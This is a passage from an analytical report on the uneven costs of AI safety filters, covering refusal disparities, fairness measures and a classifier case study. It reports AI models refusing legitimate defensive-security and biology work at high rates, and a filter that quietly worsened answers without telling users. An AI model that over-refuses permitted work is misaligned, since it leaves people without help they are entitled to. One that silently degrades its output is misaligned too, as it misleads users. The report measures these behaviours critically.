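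Of the 1,743 responses that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, only 38 openly declined. The rest avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. Since the prompts were sentence fragments, some of these responses may reflect confusion rather than a safeguard. But the model gave more of them to users who said they were Black, even when the fragments were the same, and confusion alone can't explain that difference. The model also gave less guarded answers to the dialect prompts, so a lower refusal rate can come with weaker protection.

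*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found only a small difference in refusal rates between dialects. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% of those in standard English, while two other models refused almost none. The prompts asked the models to judge the person who wrote a tweet, a request they have some reason to decline. After Llama refused a prompt once, it was more likely to refuse the same prompt again, so a user who retries has a lower chance of success than the formula for independent sessions implies.

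#### Professions

People who defend computer networks need to discuss attacks, which makes their requests resemble those of attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests from students at a US competition in which teams protect live systems against professional hackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three older models refused 12.2% of them overall. These are the rates for some of the tasks:

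| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Few people who do this work would see the average refusal rate of 12.2%. Someone who only analyzes logs would get no refusals, while someone who splits the day evenly between logs and malware would have about 17% of requests refused, and a specialist in system hardening almost 44%. Campbell and colleagues count vague answers and deflections as refusals, so some refusals still gave the user something. The rate also varies by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests and Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. The range is even wider for biologists. Weidener and colleagues found that most models refused under 7% of benign protein-design prompts, while Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%.

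Some differences between professions are easier to defend. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), four of five models refused more often when a software engineer wanted a joke about a janitor than when a janitor wanted one about a software engineer. The fifth, Grok, treated the two about equally. A developer might want a model to be more careful about mocking people with less money or status. If so, the refusals aren't false positives, even though software engineers get more of them.

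An evaluator who leaves refusals out will miss all of these differences. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, points out that many fairness audits do this because they treat refusals as missing data. Such an audit might find that a model gives equally good answers to everyone it answers, without showing that it answers some people less often.

#### Protection that wears off unevenly

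A developer who adjusts a model after its safety training can undo some of that training. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 model to recognize toxic statements about 13 groups of people, then trained it on school science questions. Its accuracy on the toxic statements fell by 6.9 points on average, but by about 14 points for statements about Muslims. The drop was also largest for statements about Muslims when the second stage used other questions.

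This loss is in protection, not usefulness, and it is uneven across groups. The groups are the people mentioned in the statements, not the people using the model. When safety training came second, the model mostly kept its other abilities. A company that retrains a model to make it more useful should therefore check whether it still protects each group.

### When badly served users leave

The average loss can fall because badly served users leave, as when virologists cancelled their subscriptions in the earlier example. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed how repeated training can make this kind of departure feed on itself. In their model, a company trains a system to minimize the average loss for its current users. People with higher losses are more likely to leave, new people join, and the company retrains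 the system on data from whoever is there. For each group,

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users.

The effect on the average appears even without retraining. Suppose a service fails on 10% of requests from a majority group of 900 users and 40% of requests from a minority group of 100. In each round, the share of each group that leaves equals its failure rate, and 90 majority users and 10 minority users join.

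| | Majority users | Minority users | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 13.0% |
| After one round | 900 | 70 | 12.2% |
| After two rounds | 900 | 52 | 11.6% |
| In the long run | 900 | 25 | 10.8% |

The average improves in every round even though the service doesn't improve for anyone. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) notes that the average can improve while accuracy for the shrinking group gets worse.

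Retraining adds to the problem because the minority in this example eventually supplies under 3% of the data instead of 10%, so its losses count for less when the system is trained to minimize average loss. The minority's failure rate may then rise above 40%, which drives away more people. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Small random differences grew until, after 500 rounds, one group supplied almost no data.

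They also tested the idea by asking 1,000 online workers to copy tweets using autocomplete systems, which were built from different proportions of tweets in African American English and standard English. The workers then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The study compared ordinary training with robust training, which guards against high loss for any reasonably large group and doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. For the African American English tweets, robust training raised the typical satisfaction score from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who would continue from 70% to 85%. Scores for standard English fell slightly.

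The survey answers came from real workers, but Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the later rounds, so nobody actually left. The workers were also copying assigned tweets rather than writing in their own dialect. The experiment supports the link between poor service and leaving better than it supports the long-run spiral.

A fix that works in one round may not last. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) studies systems that satisfy a fairness rule and points out that the best fair decision at one moment may not be the best over time, because each decision changes which users remain.

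None of these studies involved a safety filter, but the same thing could happen with one. Anthropic chose the thresholds for its early classifiers partly by limiting false positives on ordinary conversations. If a company did the same with current traffic after biologists had left, it would see fewer false positives in biology and have less reason to fix them. To avoid this, it could track the people who used the model before the filter and count those who leave because of it among the losses, since a survey of current customers could easily miss them.

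### Justifying the loss to each person

A virologist who leaves still has a complaint even when the average improves. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon based a moral theory on complaints of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf, so a large group can't win simply by adding up its members' small complaints.

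In Scanlon's best-known example, an accident traps a worker named Jones in a television station's transmitter room, where Jones is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing Jones right away would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon holds that the station should rescue Jones immediately, no matter how many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

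For safeguards, the method compares each person's loss under one option with their loss under another. Virologists lose 60 points under the targeted filter, and everyone loses 2 under the uniform filter. A virologist therefore loses 58 points more under the targeted filter, while a coder loses 2 points more under the uniform one. The virologist has the stronger complaint, so by this method the company should choose the uniform filter, even though its average loss is higher.

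The maximin rule gives the same answer here but not always. In an earlier example, a replacement filter reduced virologists' loss from 60 points to 59 and raised everyone else's to 58. Under maximin, the company should choose the replacement. Scanlon's approach handles such cases better. A virologist could complain about losing one extra point under the original filter, but a coder could complain about losing 58 extra points under the replacement, so the company should keep the original.

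The approach also explains why the loss to each user matters more than the loss per request. Scanlon restricts adding up losses across different people, but not within one person's life. Someone who has 500 one-minute delays loses more than eight hours and can complain about the whole amount, while 500 people who are delayed once can each complain only about a trivial loss.

The most common objection to comparing people one at a time is that many smaller losses can sometimes outweigh one larger one. Suppose a company could spare one virologist a loss of 60 points only by making a million other people lose 59 points each. Comparing people one at a time favors the virologist, since 60 is more than 59, but almost nobody would accept that result. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break a tie between equally strong complaints, but these complaints aren't quite equal.

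Some philosophers, including Alex Voorhoeve, therefore propose adding up complaints only when they are close enough in size to the strongest one. A million losses of 59 points would then outweigh one loss of 60, but no number of trivial delays would outweigh Jones's pain. This matches many people's judgments about both cases. However, someone has to choose a cutoff for "close enough", and using a cutoff can produce circular rankings.

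For example, suppose a loss counts against another only if it is at least half as large. One person losing 60 points is then better than a million people losing 30 each, and a million people losing 30 each is better than a billion losing 15 each. But a loss of 15 is too small to count against a loss of 60, so a billion people losing 15 each is better than one person losing 60, and the three options can't be ranked from best to worst.

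Risk creates a separate difficulty, because the people a safeguard protects usually can't be identified in advance. Suppose a filter lowers everyone's chance of dying in an engineered pandemic by one in ten million. Across eight billion people, it would save 800 lives on average. But if each person's complaint is weighted by the chance that the filter would save them, nobody has much of a complaint about going without it, and a virologist who would lose 60 points because of the filter might have a stronger complaint.

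Followers of Scanlon can avoid this by considering the complaints of the people who would actually die. Those complaints are much stronger than the virologist's, but they would be just as strong if the filter saved only one life on average. Unless the method also accounts for probability or the number of people affected, it would justify almost any filter that might prevent a death, however much useful work the filter blocked.

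## Measures between the average and the worst case, and what protecting the worst off costs

Several measures fall between the average loss, which can be low even when a few people lose a lot, and the worst-case loss, which doesn't depend on how many people bear it. Each has a setting that controls how much the largest losses count. Researchers have studied how much total benefit a decision-maker gives up by protecting the worst off.

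### The tail average

To calculate a tail average, an evaluator sorts users by loss, takes the worst-affected share and averages their losses. In the example with 1,000 users, the biology filter costs 10 virologists 60 points each and 90 health users 5 points each. The worst tenth contains exactly these people, so

tail average for the worst tenth = (10 × 60 + 90 × 5) ÷ 100 = 10.5 points.

The worst hundredth contains only the virologists, so its tail average is 60 points. If the share is 100%, the tail average equals the ordinary average, 1.05 points.

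In finance, the tail average is called conditional value at risk. Plain value at risk is the loss at the edge of the tail, which is 5 points for the worst-off 5% of users. If the virologists' loss rose from 60 to 90 points, value at risk would stay at 5, while the tail average would rise from 16 to 22.

The mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 how to find a tail average without sorting anyone. For a share s, it is the smallest value, over all choices of t, of

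t + (average of each user's loss above t) ÷ s.

With s = 0.1 and t = 5, only the virologists have losses above t, and the formula gives 5 + (0.01 × 55) ÷ 0.1 = 10.5. A developer can therefore search for t and a filter's settings together, which makes it practical to minimize the tail average.

The tail average is also the worst-case average loss over a limited uncertainty set, here a set of possible user mixes. If no user's weight can exceed ten times its normal value, the worst mix of these users has an average loss of 10.5 points. Averaging over the worst tenth therefore means planning for shifts that raise any user's weight by up to a factor of ten.

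In this example, the worst-off tenth's average loss of 10.5 points adds nothing to what the overall average already shows. Exactly a tenth of users lose anything, so it equals 1.05 ÷ 0.1, and it would be the same if the filter took 10.5 points from each of 100 users. The virologists' losses show up only when the tail average covers a smaller share of users, so an evaluator should report it for several shares. The result also depends on whether losses are counted by user or by request. The filter makes 1,050 of 100,000 requests newly fail, so the worst hundredth of requests loses 100 points, while the worst hundredth of users loses 60.

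Noise can inflate a tail average, just as it inflates the largest loss in a long list of tasks. Suppose a safeguard has no effect, a model succeeds on 85% of requests, and an evaluator tests the model on 100 requests from each user without the safeguard and another 100 with it. The tenth of users with the largest measured losses would appear to lose almost 9 percentage points on average. In both cases, the remedy is to measure the loss again on new data.

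### Power means

A tail average has a sharp cutoff, and anyone just outside the tail counts for nothing. A power mean counts everyone but gives larger losses more influence:

power mean = (w₁L₁ᵖ + w₂L₂ᵖ + … + wₙLₙᵖ)^(1/p),

where the weights add up to 1. With p = 1 this is the average loss, and as p grows it approaches the worst-case loss. The table compares the biology filter with the uniform filter, which takes 2 points from everyone.

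| p | Biology filter (points) | Uniform filter (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 37.9 | 2 |
| No limit | 60 | 2 |

The two filters tie when p is about 1.26, so giving large losses even a little extra weight is enough to favor the uniform filter.

A power mean is the equal loss for everybody that would be as bad as the real, uneven losses. With p = 2, for example, the biology filter is as bad as one that takes 6.2 points from everybody. A company can therefore choose p by deciding what equal loss it would consider as bad as the real ones. If it decides on 4 points, its p is about 1.65. This may be hard to decide, but it is easier than choosing an exponent directly.

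α-fairness is a similar family of objectives for dividing up benefits instead of losses. Setting α to 0 maximizes the total benefit, and letting it grow without limit leads to max-min fairness, which makes the smallest benefit as large as possible (Glazner and Leshem, 2026, *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*). Setting α to 1 gives proportional fairness, which means that no other division would produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, admit that the idea of a right objective can be "fairly nebulous" and examine how each choice affects efficiency and fairness.

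### The price of robustness

Another way to avoid the extremes is to plan for only a limited number of things going wrong at once. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim set this limit with a budget, Γ. It ranges from zero, which means planning as if every estimate were right, to the number of uncertain quantities, which means protecting against all of them taking their worst values together, as Soyster's original 1973 method did.

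In their numerical example, a planner chooses from 200 items and wants the most valuable selection that weighs no more than 4,000 units. The items have values from 16 to 77 and listed weights from 20 to 29, but each true weight can differ from the listed one by up to 10%.

| Budget Γ | Value of the selection | Value given up | Chance of exceeding the weight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | 0% | about half |
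| 14.1 | 5,557 | 0.63% | at most 17.6% |
| 25.5 | 5,531 | 1.09% | at most 4.2% |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.54% | at most 0.57% |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | none |

A budget of 36.8 means that 36 items can take their worst weights and one more can go 80% of the way to its worst weight. Giving up 1.54% of the value cuts the risk from about one in two to less than one in 170, while removing the rest of the risk means giving up another 4%. Full protection sacrifices so much value because it guards against all the chosen items being overweight together, which almost never happens by chance.

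This method is closely related to the tail average. When the budget Γ is a whole number, the planner allows for the Γ largest possible errors among the chosen items, and the sum of those errors is Γ times their mean.

The probabilities in the table assume that the weights vary independently and are as likely to be too low as too high, but losses from a safeguard are often correlated. For example, a classifier that misreads questions about viruses will probably misread questions about vaccines too. A company could still plan for a new filter to go wrong in, say, three of 30 subjects, but it couldn't use these probabilities to show that three is enough.

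### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the price of fairness in 2011. It is the share of the total benefit that a decision-maker gives up for a fairer division:

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fair division) ÷ largest possible total.

Suppose a company has 40 hours of staff time each week to review harmless requests that its filter has blocked. Ten customers are waiting, and each gains one unit of benefit if staff clear all of their requests, or a proportional part if staff clear some. Five customers have simple requests that take 4 hours per customer to review, and the other five have complicated requests that take 40 hours per customer.

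| How staff divide the time | Cleared for each simple case | Cleared for each complicated case | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 100% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Max-min fairness | 18% | 18% | 1.8 |

The largest possible total is also 5.5, so proportional fairness does not reduce the total here. Max-min fairness reduces it by 67%, because raising everyone to the same level uses more than 36 of the 40 hours on the complicated cases.

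This example is the worst possible one for max-min fairness with ten parties. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proved that with n parties,

price of max-min fairness ≤ 1 − 4n ÷ (n + 1)².

The limit is 1 − 8/9 = 11% for two parties, 1 − 40/121 = 67% for ten and 96% for a hundred. It applies only if every party could reach the same maximum benefit when given priority. The set of possible outcomes must also be convex, meaning that any blend of two possible outcomes is possible too. Staff hours meet the second condition because staff can split them in any proportion.

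Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, found the exact limits for more general cases. They confirmed that the max-min formula is exact when all parties have the same maximum. For proportional fairness between two parties, they lowered the limit from 8.6% to 6.7%.

When the parties' maximums differ, the price of fairness, meaning the share of the highest possible total that is lost, can be much higher. Max-min fairness then gives priority to whoever gets the smallest fraction of their own maximum. Suppose ten parties share a resource that is worth 100 to one of them and 1 to each of the others. An equal split gives everyone a tenth of their maximum, for a total of 10.9 instead of 100, so 89% is lost. Cao and colleagues show that for proportional fairness, the upper limit on the price of fairness approaches 1 − 1/n, or 90% for ten parties, when one party can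 gain far more than the rest.

If the resource comes in indivisible pieces, max-min fairness can give up almost all of the total, even with only two parties. Suppose one customer has a 100-hour job and a 1-hour job, another has only a 1-hour job, and 100 hours are available. Doing the 100-hour job alone gives the largest total. Max-min fairness requires doing the two short jobs instead, which uses 2 hours and gives up 98% of that total. Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015), in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, call cases like this pathological and calculate the loss when item size is limited. If the largest item uses at most a tenth of the resource, max-min fairness between two parties reduces the total by at most 10%.

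#### Why the limits overstate typical losses

Each limit describes the worst case its conditions allow, and ordinary cases can be far from it. In the review example, the price of fairness was 67% because complicated cases took ten times as long as simple ones. If they took twice as long, max-min fairness would produce a total of 6.7 instead of 7.5, an 11% loss. If all ten cases were simple, staff could clear them all and the price of fairness would be zero. Cao and colleagues also cite a study that found a small price of fairness in the standard model of kidney exchange, in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors.

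Glazner and Leshem prove a more general result in their September 2026 paper. They assume that each person's value for each item is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that extremely high values are rare enough, which rules out some heavy-tailed distributions. As the numbers of people and items grow together, the price of max-min fairness then tends to zero, because almost everyone can find an item they value nearly as much as anybody does.

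How quickly the price falls depends on how the values are distributed. With 1,000 people and 1,000 items, the formulas in the paper imply a price of at most about 0.6% if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If values follow an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, the price could be about a third, and even with a million people it could be 22%.

Success rates can't exceed 100%, so in that respect safety costs are more like the evenly spread values. But they violate the independence assumption, because when a filter misclassifies virology, all the virologists lose together, and adding more users doesn't help them.

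### The dispute over bail and public services

Studies of algorithms and race have measured the cost of fairness with real data. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) examined how judges might use risk scores to decide which defendants to detain before trial. One scoring tool, COMPAS, had drawn criticism for its results in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants there who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled risky.

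Suppose a defendant has probability p of committing a violent crime if released, and detaining someone has a cost of c, measured in crimes prevented. The net benefit of detaining this defendant is then p − c. Total benefit is greatest under a rule that courts detain everyone for whom p is at least c, regardless of race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that this rule satisfies one idea of equality, since it holds everyone to the same standard.

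Other definitions of fairness require equal outcomes between groups. Statistical parity requires equal detention rates. Conditional statistical parity requires equal detention rates among defendants who are alike in some relevant way, such as their number of prior convictions. Predictive equality requires equal false-positive rates, so that people who would not have committed a violent crime are equally likely to be detained in each group.

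Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best way to satisfy statistical parity or predictive equality is to use a separate cutoff for each group. For example, a court might detain Black defendants with a risk of at least 20% and white defendants with a risk of at least 10%. It would then release a Black defendant with a 19% risk and detain a white defendant with an 11% risk. Detaining the first instead of the second would prevent 0.08 more crimes on average, with the same number of people detained. The cost of the fairness rule is the sum of such differences.

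They then estimated that cost from the Broward County data, with every rule detaining 30% of defendants:

| Fairness rule | Detainees whom the single cutoff would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

Out of every 1,000 defendants, about 51 of the 300 people detained would therefore be different under statistical parity. But the single cutoff would detain Black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants, 40% compared with 18%. Among defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

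These estimates leave out the long-term effects of detention, and they treat every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally costly. They also rely on arrest data, which depend on where the police look and whom they look for.

By contrast, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, made programs much fairer with almost no loss of accuracy by adjusting the selection cutoff for each group. They studied programs in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could not help everyone and used predictions to decide whom to help. They measured accuracy as the share of selected people who were in need, and measured fairness by comparing the share of each group's people in need who were selected.

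Both studies adjusted cutoffs by group, so the technique doesn't explain the disagreement. The size of the adjustment may explain part of it. Suppose a fairness rule raises the cutoff by d for one group and lowers it by d for another. A larger d changes the decision for more people, and the additional people are further from the best cutoff, so changing their decisions does more harm. The total loss therefore grows roughly with the square of d, and halving d cuts the loss to about a quarter. A small adjustment can thus do very little harm even where a large one does a lot.

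The quality of the predictions also matters, because exchanging some people near the cutoff for others makes little difference if the scores barely distinguish them. The two studies also used different fairness rules and counted different costs, so the results from Florida and from social programs don't refute each other. Rodolfa and colleagues add that fairness depends on both the predictions and how people act on them.

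### Levelling down

A decision-maker can satisfy some fairness rules without helping anyone. If a rule requires equal losses for all users, a company with the biology filter could comply by making every user lose 60 points. The gap between virologists and coders would disappear, but the average loss would rise from 1.05 to 60 points.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in at least one way, which many people find absurd. Larry Temkin, another philosopher, accepts that it would be better in one way, but argues that equality is only one of several things that matter, so levelling down can still be much worse overall.

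Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many methods for making systems fair reach equality by lowering performance for the groups that were doing well, and sometimes for every group. They would rather developers set minimum standards that raise performance for the groups that do badly.

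Raising someone's loss can never lower a tail average, a power mean or the worst-case loss, so levelling down never improves any of these measures. But the worst-case loss can stay the same when other people's losses rise. If virologists lose 60 points, it is 60 whether everyone else loses nothing or also loses 60. One remedy is to break ties by comparing the second-largest loss, then the third, and so on.

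### How far the comparison with safeguards goes

A filter that scores requests works much like the rule for bail. It estimates the probability that a request is harmful and blocks it if that probability is above a cutoff. If harmless virology questions look more suspicious than harmless coding questions, a single cutoff will block a larger share of the virology questions. Equalizing the false-positive rates would require a higher cutoff for virology, which would also let through more of the dangerous virology requests.

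But an AI filter can't plausibly treat every misuse as equally harmful, as the bail study treats every crime. Suppose that misuse of a virology answer would do 100 times as much harm as misuse of a coding answer, and that wrongly blocking a request does equal harm in both fields. When harmful requests are rare, the rule with the greatest total benefit uses a cutoff about 100 times lower for virology. In the bail study, separate cutoffs met a fairness requirement but reduced the total benefit. For a filter, they can give the greatest total benefit even without a fairness requirement, so a higher false-positive rate in virology doesn't by itself show that a company has made a mistake.

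A company can also make the trade-off less severe. Sharma and colleagues found that using a larger classifier does this. Verifying that a customer works at a vaccine laboratory also helps, because it lowers the probability that the customer's requests are harmful and so justifies letting more of them through. Virologists then lose less without anyone else having to lose more.

The limits on the price of fairness are less useful for safeguards. A company that chooses between two finished filters can't blend them in any proportion, so the limits for convex sets don't apply. The percentages can also mislead because they are shares of the total benefit. Suppose a model succeeds on 85% of requests without a filter, 83.95% with the biology filter and 83% with the uniform filter. Choosing the uniform filter to protect virologists has a price of fairness of only 1.1%, although it raises the average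 safety cost by 90%.

### When the measures agree

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between these measures when one safeguard has a lower tail average than another at every share of users, from the single worst-off user to the whole population. That safeguard is then better by every measure that gives larger losses at least as much weight as smaller ones, including the average, the worst-case loss and all power means with p of 1 or more.

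This is because any such weighting by size of loss is a mixture of tail averages. For example, a measure that counts the worst tenth of users eleven times as much as everyone else is half the overall average and half the average for the worst tenth. A safeguard that is better on both averages is therefore better on the mixture. The same holds for an average of the harm to each user, as long as harm grows at least in proportion to the loss.

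Suppose the company revises the biology filter. Virologists now lose 40 points instead of 60 and health users lose 4 instead of 5, but 100 of the 300 writers, who used to lose nothing, lose 1 point each. These are the tail averages, in points:

| Worst-affected share of users | Biology filter | Revised filter | Uniform filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| 5% | 16 | 11.2 | 2 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 7.6 | 2 |
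| 20% | 5.25 | 4.3 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 1.72 | 2 |
| 100% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 2 |

The revised filter is better than the original at every share, including those between the rows, so nobody has to choose a value of p or a tail size. However, the condition doesn't cover measures that disregard the size of the losses, such as the share of users who lose anything, which doubles from 10% to 20%. The condition also doesn't depend on who bears each loss, so the 100 writers could still object to the change.

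The original filter and the uniform filter fail the condition. The uniform filter has the lower tail average for any share of users below 52.5%, and the original has the lower one for any larger share. The uniform filter is therefore better for someone who cares about the worst-off half of users or any smaller group, and the original is better for someone who cares only about the average. An evaluator can publish the 52.5% figure so that readers can see which filter suits the share they care about.

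Comparing only the average and the worst-case loss can miss large differences between safety measures. Suppose one filter takes 10 points from each of 100 users and nothing from the other 900, while another takes 12 points from each of 10 users and 1 point from each of the other 990. The first filter has both the lower average loss (1.0 against 1.11) and the lower worst-case loss (10 against 12). But its worst-off tenth of users lose 10 points on average, compared with 2.1 under the second filter, and a power mean with p = 2 also ranks the second filter as better.

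Comparisons across tasks have a similar problem. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt compare a benchmark to an election, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. They examined seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks and eleven that combine each task's ranking of the models. The more the rankings differed between tasks, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking.

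When a benchmark combines rankings, adding another safeguard can reverse the order of two already being compared. Suppose safeguard A causes a smaller loss than safeguard B on three of five tasks, so A has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. The evaluator then adds safeguard C, which comes last on those three tasks and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now wins, although neither has changed. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no reasonable way of combining rankings can always avoid this kind of reversal.

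Averaging scores avoids that problem but is sensitive to the scale of each test. Suppose A does 10 points better than B on a virology test and 6 points worse on a health test, so A is ahead on average. If half of the virology questions had faulty answer keys and every model failed them, A's lead on that test would shrink to about 5 points and B would move ahead overall. An evaluator should therefore try removing tasks, rescaling them and adding other safeguards before announcing that one safeguard causes a smaller average loss than another. If one safeguard causes a smaller loss on every task, none of these changes can put the other ahead on average.

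## Claude Fable 5: one safeguard measured by session, benchmark, subject and user

Several people measured how often the safeguard filters on Claude Fable 5 trigger, and their figures range from 0.03% to nearly 100%. The figures differ mostly because they use different denominators.

The filters extend the Constitutional Classifiers described earlier. At launch on June 9, 2026, they screened for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a filter flags a request, Anthropic's apps pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user, while developers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

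Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious. In biology and chemistry, it sent most requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, because it wanted to release the model quickly and had not yet built anything more precise. A fourth safeguard was meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. Unlike the others, it at first made answers worse without telling the user.

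### What each figure counts

Besides publishing its launch figure for sessions, Anthropic estimated the hidden restriction at about 0.03% of traffic. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes this estimate from the system card. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Fable 5 before release with the fallback on and recorded how often the fallback was used. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test by seconds0, used harmless exam questions from eight subjects.

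| Who measured | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 0.03% | Traffic affected by the restriction on AI development |
| Anthropic | under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
| Artificial Analysis | about 8% | Tasks in an index made up of ten tests |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% | Long tasks for AI agents |
| seconds0 | 36% | 120 exam questions, 15 from each subject |
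| Vals AI | nearly 100% | Questions about biology and cybersecurity |

The 5% and 8% figures can both be correct. Artificial Analysis's fallbacks came mostly from science questions, which are probably more common in tests of AI models than in ordinary use. The rate per request could also be much lower than either figure. If every session had ten requests and each affected session had one fallback, a rate of 5% per session would be 0.5% per request.

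The session figure is also compatible with a near-total block on biology. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. If so, sessions with a biology query must have made up less than about 5% of the total. A biologist could have had a fallback in almost every session without much effect on the overall rate.

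The 36% from seconds0 depends on the choice of subjects. Five of the eight were in or near the areas the classifiers cover, and the other three (high-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics) had no blocks. A tester who picked only subjects like those three would have reported 0%.

None of these rates include the effect of Anthropic's data retention rule. Anthropic began to keep all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, including requests that no classifier flagged, so that it could investigate misuse. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to do its verified evaluation under that rule. ARC Prize therefore lost the whole evaluation, even though its refusal rate was zero.

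### Vals AI's two scores

Vals AI's two ways of scoring refusals gave these results for Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback:

| Test | With fallback answers | Refusals as failures | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 |

On GPQA Diamond, the change moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The overall index hardly moved because it gives this kind of science almost no weight. Even if GPQA caused the whole drop in the index, its weight could be at most 0.22 ÷ 37.62, or about 0.6%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU as the tests the fallback mainly affected. MMLU Pro is a broad test of knowledge with text, and MMMU is one with images.

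The two GPQA scores also show roughly how many questions the classifiers stopped. The test has 198 questions. Fable 5 got 110 of them (55.56%) right by itself, so at most 88 were refused. Opus 4.8 answered about 75 more correctly, so at least that many were refused. The refusal rate was therefore between 38% and 44%.

That is a long way from 100%, but GPQA Diamond includes a lot of physics. Only 93 of its questions are about chemistry and 19 about biology. If the classifiers had stopped all 112, Fable 5 could not have scored above 43%. It scored higher, so it must have answered at least 24 of the 112 correctly, including at least five about chemistry. Vals AI could therefore have seen nearly every biology question refused while a fair number of chemistry questions got through.

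Neither run used the model without its filters, so the scores don't show how much the filters lower performance. A customer with the fallback can lose at most 6.8 points on this test, since even a perfect model without filters would score only 100%. That limit is low partly because Opus 4.8 is already so good at exam questions. The loss could be much larger in open-ended research. When Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, they preferred those from Mythos 5, the version without the filters, to those from Opus models about 80% of the time.

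Artificial Analysis published only the score with fallbacks, but the effect of the fallbacks can be estimated for one of its tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8, and fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of questions. If Opus 4.8 answered those about as well as it answered the rest, it contributed roughly 4 of the 53 points. Counting the refusals as failures would then lower Fable 5's score to about 49%, still above that of Opus 4.8.

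### When two models share a task

On an exam question, either Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 gives the answer. A long task is harder to score because Fable 5 may do most of the work before a classifier sends one step to Opus 4.8.

Agents' Last Exam reports pass rates of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall, along with a refusal rate of about 35%. If 35% of tasks had been diverted, the overall pass rate would be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%. The reported 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted. The refusal rate and the pass rates probably count different things, so multiplying one by the other wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how much the filters lower performance.

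The choice of score still affects how the model compares with other models. On the tasks Fable 5 handled alone, it was 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and 1 point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On all tasks, it was 2 points behind GPT-5.5.

Anthropic released the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1, and Vals AI published enough detail to calculate its scores in all three ways. The fallback models were now Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.

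| Test | Tasks with fallback help | Fallback counted | Counted as failures | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
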